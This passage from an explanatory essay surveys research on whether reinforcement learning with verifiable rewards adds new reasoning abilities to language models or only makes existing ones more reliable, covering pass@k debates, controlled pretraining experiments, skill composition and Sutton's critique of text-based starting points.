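The conclusion depends on how many attempts are reasonable. A Go program that moves at random would beat a champion if it played enough games, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaZero learned nothing from self-play. Yue and colleagues accept that random text would also contain the right answer after an astronomical number of attempts, but they argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible.

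Whether training increases breadth also depends on what "able to do" means. Suppose a model counts as able to do a task only if it succeeds at least half the time. The base model in the example can then do neither problem, and the trained model can do one. By that standard, training increased the model's breadth, even though it reduced the number of problems the model could ever solve. The stricter standard is usually more relevant. Someone who asks for legal advice can't pick the one sound answer out of 100, although a programmer with good automatic tests can pick out the one correct program.

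### Problems the base model never solved

Several later studies found abilities that seemed to be missing from the starting model. ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer than usual on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The researchers reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest where the original model was weakest. However, the original model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so ProRL did not test reinforcement learning on a purely pretrained model.

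*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that navigates mazes from images. On mazes with at least two turns and five steps, the base model never succeeded in up to 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think that the drop in pass@k hides new abilities. In a typical setup, a model makes eight attempts at each training question. If one is correct, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

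$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1$$

More training on that question can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so the model loses rare successes on other questions. In one of their runs, 15 extra passes through the training questions raised average accuracy on two mathematics tests from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

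Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) similarly describes training as a two-stage process that can both reduce and expand what a model can solve. So a drop in the total number of solvable problems doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new.

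Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach either, because a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts still has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Stronger evidence comes from changing the training. When Chen and colleagues trained only on questions where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Their full method, which mostly concentrates on the same questions, raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, while a standard algorithm lowered it to 46.7%. The contest has only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 16, 19 and 14 solved, and the differences rest on very few problems.

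DeepSeek's algorithm couldn't have learned from the rewards on those questions, because when every answer in a group fails, every advantage is zero. Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of its group, so the model at least learned to avoid its usual mistakes.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to deal with these questions. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A few examples made a large difference, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher, so the result is compatible with the claim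 that distillation adds abilities and reinforcement learning makes them reliable.

### A test with a known training set

Nobody can say exactly what a commercial language model was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new or was already there but rarely appeared. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the training data themselves. They pretrained small models on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

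On problems of the original length, reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy on a single attempt but not its pass@128, the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. This matches what Yue and colleagues found. But when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than the model had seen, pass@128 rose on longer problems by up to 42 points. Those training problems were at what Zhang and colleagues call the model's "edge of competence", where it usually but not always fails. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard.

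Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides had studied different kinds of problem. Ordinary mathematics and coding tests resemble the pretraining data, so there is less room for reinforcement learning to add new abilities. The studies that found large gains tended to use tasks rare in that data. This difference explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because Chen and colleagues found some newly solvable problems on ordinary mathematics tests too.

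*New* also has more than one meaning here. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is

$$0.7^{30} \approx 0.00002$$

so even 256 attempts would give it only about a 0.6% chance of success. If training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it will solve the problem about 21% of the time in a single attempt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the apparent emergence of new abilities in this way. The model can already do every step, but it can solve the whole problem only after it becomes more reliable.

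Making a model better at small steps can therefore greatly increase the number of long tasks it can complete. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that translated 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A base model that had seen both languages might know how to translate most individual lines, but it is hard to imagine the model finishing the project through repeated sampling.

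Some new abilities may not fit this explanation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features, or patterns of activity inside a network, that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. The paper interprets them as reasoning behaviour that training built from scratch, but the features could have existed earlier and served another purpose.

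### From trained tasks to untrained ones

Solving longer problems of a familiar kind shows fairly modest generality. Changing the task is a more demanding test. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues trained models to make 24 from the numbers on four playing cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with reinforcement learning got better at the new version, while models trained to imitate worked solutions got worse. The results were similar for a navigation task in which the researchers changed how directions were given.

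The title overstates the contrast. The model needed some training on examples to give answers in a usable format before reinforcement learning could work. Both tests also changed one rule of a familiar task, which is a much smaller change than moving from card games to contract law.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could transfer a skill to a new setting. Their problems used the same arithmetic but different subject matter, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. That 1% is about 100 million tokens, which is a small share of the data but a lot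 of text by human standards.

A model also has to combine skills it learned separately, since developers can't train it on every combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that required both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

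Training on combinations works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first was needed for the second, then tested models on chains of three:

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These models had learned something about chaining that applied beyond pairs. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a similar effect in a number game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained with reinforcement learning could handle more numbers than they had practised with and use arrangements of operations they hadn't seen. But they still had trouble with expressions such as $a - (b \times (c + d))$, where most of the operations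 are nested on the right.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has never seen an example. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models practised chains of three to five problems. Those that had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains improved a lot, while those that knew only the separate skills didn't improve at all. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026) still describes the effect of reinforcement learning on this ability as much less studied than that of supervised training.

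These experiments mostly support the view that pretraining supplies the range of subjects and at least a weak version of most skills, while reinforcement learning makes those skills reliable and extends them to longer or slightly different problems. When the starting model has almost no relevant ability, the rewards are usually too rare to help. However, many of these experiments used fairly small models. The models of Zhang and colleagues had 100 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3-Base. Larger models with much longer training may transfer their skills more widely.

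### Whether to start with text at all

Sutton thinks that language models are the wrong starting point. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the models imitate what people say instead of learning to predict the results of their own actions. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a real goal, because doing so isn't meant to change anything in the world. He argued that without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so a model can't learn from its experience.

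This criticism applies better to a purely pretrained model than to R1-Zero, which wrote millions of answers and changed according to whether they were correct. Sutton regards mathematics as a special case because working out the consequences of assumptions differs from learning how the world behaves. That seems right, but developers also train models to use computers, where a model can observe the consequences of actions such as deleting a file. His point about experience is harder to answer, because R1-Zero learned from its own attempts only during training, not while people were using it.

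In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), Han and colleagues propose using rewards from the beginning of training. They argue that next-token prediction mixes reasoning with knowledge, so models reason well mainly about familiar material. When they gave language models simple programming tasks in obscure languages, the models did poorly, despite being good at programming in common languages. They also point to Go, where programs that learned only from self-play surpassed the version of AlphaGo that first learned from human games. They would first train a model through reinforcement learning on simple artificial tasks, and keep its knowledge in a separate memory.

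The analogy with Go is weaker than it looks, because self-play gives even a beginner regular wins, while a network with random parameters almost never proves a theorem by accident. Han and colleagues recognise this problem, so they want to start with simple tasks and a limited set of tokens. AdA's success with gradually harder tasks gives their plan some support. But they would still need a series of artificial tasks that leads from simple puzzles to law or medicine, and text currently provides that breadth without anyone designing it.

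Genewein and colleagues take a position between these views. They leave open how well reinforcement learning adds general decision-making to a pretrained model. They suggest that once high-quality text runs out, models could keep improving by training on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

Researchers could investigate the open question by training a model to make decisions in some fields, such as software and games, and testing it in others, such as managing a warehouse. If it improved in the untrained fields, it would probably have learned something general about making decisions. But the pretraining text would have to contain little about warehouses, or the test might only reveal a skill the model already had. Zhang and colleagues could rule this out because they had generated every word problem themselves, but nobody can generate all the pretraining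 text for a model like Astra.
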